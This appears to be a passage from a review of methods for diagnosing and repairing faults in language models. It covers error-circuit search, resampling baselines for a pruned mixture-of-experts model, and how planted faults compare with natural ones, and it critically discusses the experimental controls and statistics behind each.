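2. Let the model write four new answers to each problem with some rows switched off. Score the final answers and the reasoning, and adjust the switches to favour the better answers. This matters because the model may go wrong in ways that the fixed corrections don't cover.
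3. Switch rows back on in groups wherever this barely affects accuracy. The rows still off are the "error circuit".
4. Switch every row back on and train only the rows in the circuit, using the corrected answers.

The search looks for parts that the model does better without, while a rescue test looks for values that a successful run has and the failing run lacks. The two methods could therefore select different weights for the same failure.

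Each circuit contained about 1.4–1.5% of the MLP rows. The table gives accuracy on the public GSM8K benchmark.

| Model | Original | Circuit switched off | Circuit trained | Circuit from step 1 only, trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 84% | 91% | 87% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 76% | 77% | 73% | 50% |

The rise from 80% to 91% is the most impressive result, but LoRA reached 88% with the same training data, so at most 3 of the 11 points reflect an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison also used a single random seed. In Llama the advantage is 27 points, mainly because LoRA made the model much worse. The method may have avoided that damage because it trained only a small part of the model, regardless of which part.

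Liu and colleagues didn't report the obvious control, which is to train an equal number of randomly chosen rows. They did test ten random circuits of the same size on two types of error per model, but only by switching them off. This gave 0–13.5% accuracy on average, compared with 90–95% for the circuits they had found. The difference is good evidence that switching off those particular rows matters, but it doesn't show that they are the best rows to train. In Llama-3.1-8B, 1.4% of the MLP rows is about 15,000 rows and at least 60 million weights, which could be enough to learn the corrections almost regardless of which rows are chosen.

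The circuits also depended on wording. To study one type of error at a time, Liu and colleagues generated 100 variations of a problem with different names and numbers. For one type, switching off the circuit raised Qwen's accuracy from 1% to 91%. When they reworded the problems without changing the numbers or the solution, switching off the same circuit raised accuracy only from 17% to 25%. Across five types of error, the average gain on reworded problems was 15 percentage points in Qwen and 46 in Llama. They then repeated the search on two of Qwen's reworded sets, and switching off the new circuits raised accuracy to 95% on both. At least in Qwen, much of what the search finds seems specific to the wording of the problems rather than the mistake they share.

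### Drawing another answer

A model that samples its answers may succeed on a second attempt without any repair. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (Jha, 2026) shows how large this effect can be in a pruned programming model. Jha started with Ornith-1.5-122B, a mixture-of-experts model with 256 experts in each layer, and kept 64 of them. On 120 programming problems, the pruned model solved 71 and repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 44. The unpruned model solved 107 and never did this. Both models stored their weights at about 2 bits, and the experts they shared were identical byte for byte, so removing the other experts must have caused the loops.

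Jha first tried to stop the loops without training. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, designed an edit to remove the directions that four attention heads wrote most strongly during loops. On the 120 problems used to design the edit, the edited model solved 81, ten more than before. On 124 other problems, it solved 68, compared with 74 for the unedited model. The second test also allowed longer answers, which may have changed the result. But the 95% interval for the difference was −12.9 to +3.2 percentage points, so there is no evidence that the original gain would carry over.

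The next repair returned two experts to each layer and trained small corrections to the other 64, so that each layer's output came closer to the unpruned model's. It seemed to help, but Jha noticed that running the model again rescued problems that had hit the token limit about as often as the repair did. Jha therefore added a resampling baseline, which discarded any answer that started to loop or ran out of tokens and drew another, up to three answers in total. The decision to resample depends only on the answer's text, not on whether the answer is correct.

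Jha fixed the rules in advance and tested both versions on 130 new problems, with the same sampling penalty to discourage repetition.

| Model | Solved on the first draw | Solved within three draws |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned | 89 | 104 |
| Pruned, with restored experts and corrections | 100 | 116 |

Redrawing alone solved 15 of the 41 problems (37%) that the pruned model had failed on its first attempt. Someone who collected those 41 failures, edited the model and gave it new attempts could have credited the edit with all 15. The repair solved another 12 problems on top of redrawing, a gain of 9.2 points with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 15.4. This is strong evidence that the repair helps on new problems, at least for this model and this kind of task.

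The repair is weaker evidence of what had gone wrong. Jha never tested the restored experts and the trained corrections separately on new problems, so either could account for the gain. The repair also cut the number of finished but wrong answers from 16 to 8 and the number of loops from 9 to 4. Both fell by about half, which suggests that the repair improved the model in general instead of fixing the cause of the loops.

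### How closely planted faults resemble natural ones

Fan and colleagues point out that when a repair of a natural error fails, the method may have missed the cause, or there may be no cause that editing a few weights could remove. Planted faults rule out the second explanation because the experimenter knows that a repair exists, but they also make the problem easier in ways that natural failures may not.

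The most important difference is how far the damage spreads. Bolla and colleagues' fixed rule always edited 64 columns in each of two layers. In one test on SmolLM2, it restored accuracy to 75.0% when the fault covered the same number of columns and layers, but only to 15.6% when the fault covered 256 columns per layer, and 4.7% when it covered 64 columns in each of four layers. A search that could edit more columns and layers got above 70% in both harder cases on SmolLM2, but scored zero in both on Pythia. These results come from a single random seed, but they show how much a method can benefit when its designers know what kind of fault to expect.

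Compression changes nearly every weight in a model, and Hu and Ramachandran had to restore about a fifth of the layers on average to recover half of the lost accuracy. A method that finds one badly corrupted matrix may therefore be of little use for compressed models.

Bolla and colleagues also applied their projection to three models with no planted damage, using 24 questions in four wordings each. The average number of right answers out of 96 rose from 45 to 46.3 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and fell from 29 to 28.3 in SmolLM2 and from 10 to 6 in Pythia. These results contrast sharply with those for the planted faults, but models this small may not have learned many of the answers, in which case no projection could supply them.

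Fan and colleagues had more success with a natural failure, in which the undamaged Qwen3.5-27B often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer. An edit that weakened one direction in layer 8 raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. The best edit reached 63.8% by raising one type of bias by the same amount in every linear-attention layer. The failure may still have had a local cause, such as a few faulty weights, but finding one wasn't necessary to improve accuracy.

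Some natural faults are local. A hardware error can flip a single bit in a stored weight, and pruning can delete a super weight. Planted-fault tests are most relevant to cases like these, provided the planted fault leaves no traces that a real one wouldn't. Aluguvelly notes that a flipped bit in a bfloat16 weight gives another valid bfloat16 number, so an agent that searches for leftover 32-bit digits wouldn't find it.

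For compression failures, a more useful test would plant a series of faults that all cause the same drop in accuracy but affect different numbers of weights, from a handful to the whole model. The number of affected weights at which the diagnosis stops working would indicate which natural failures it could plausibly explain.
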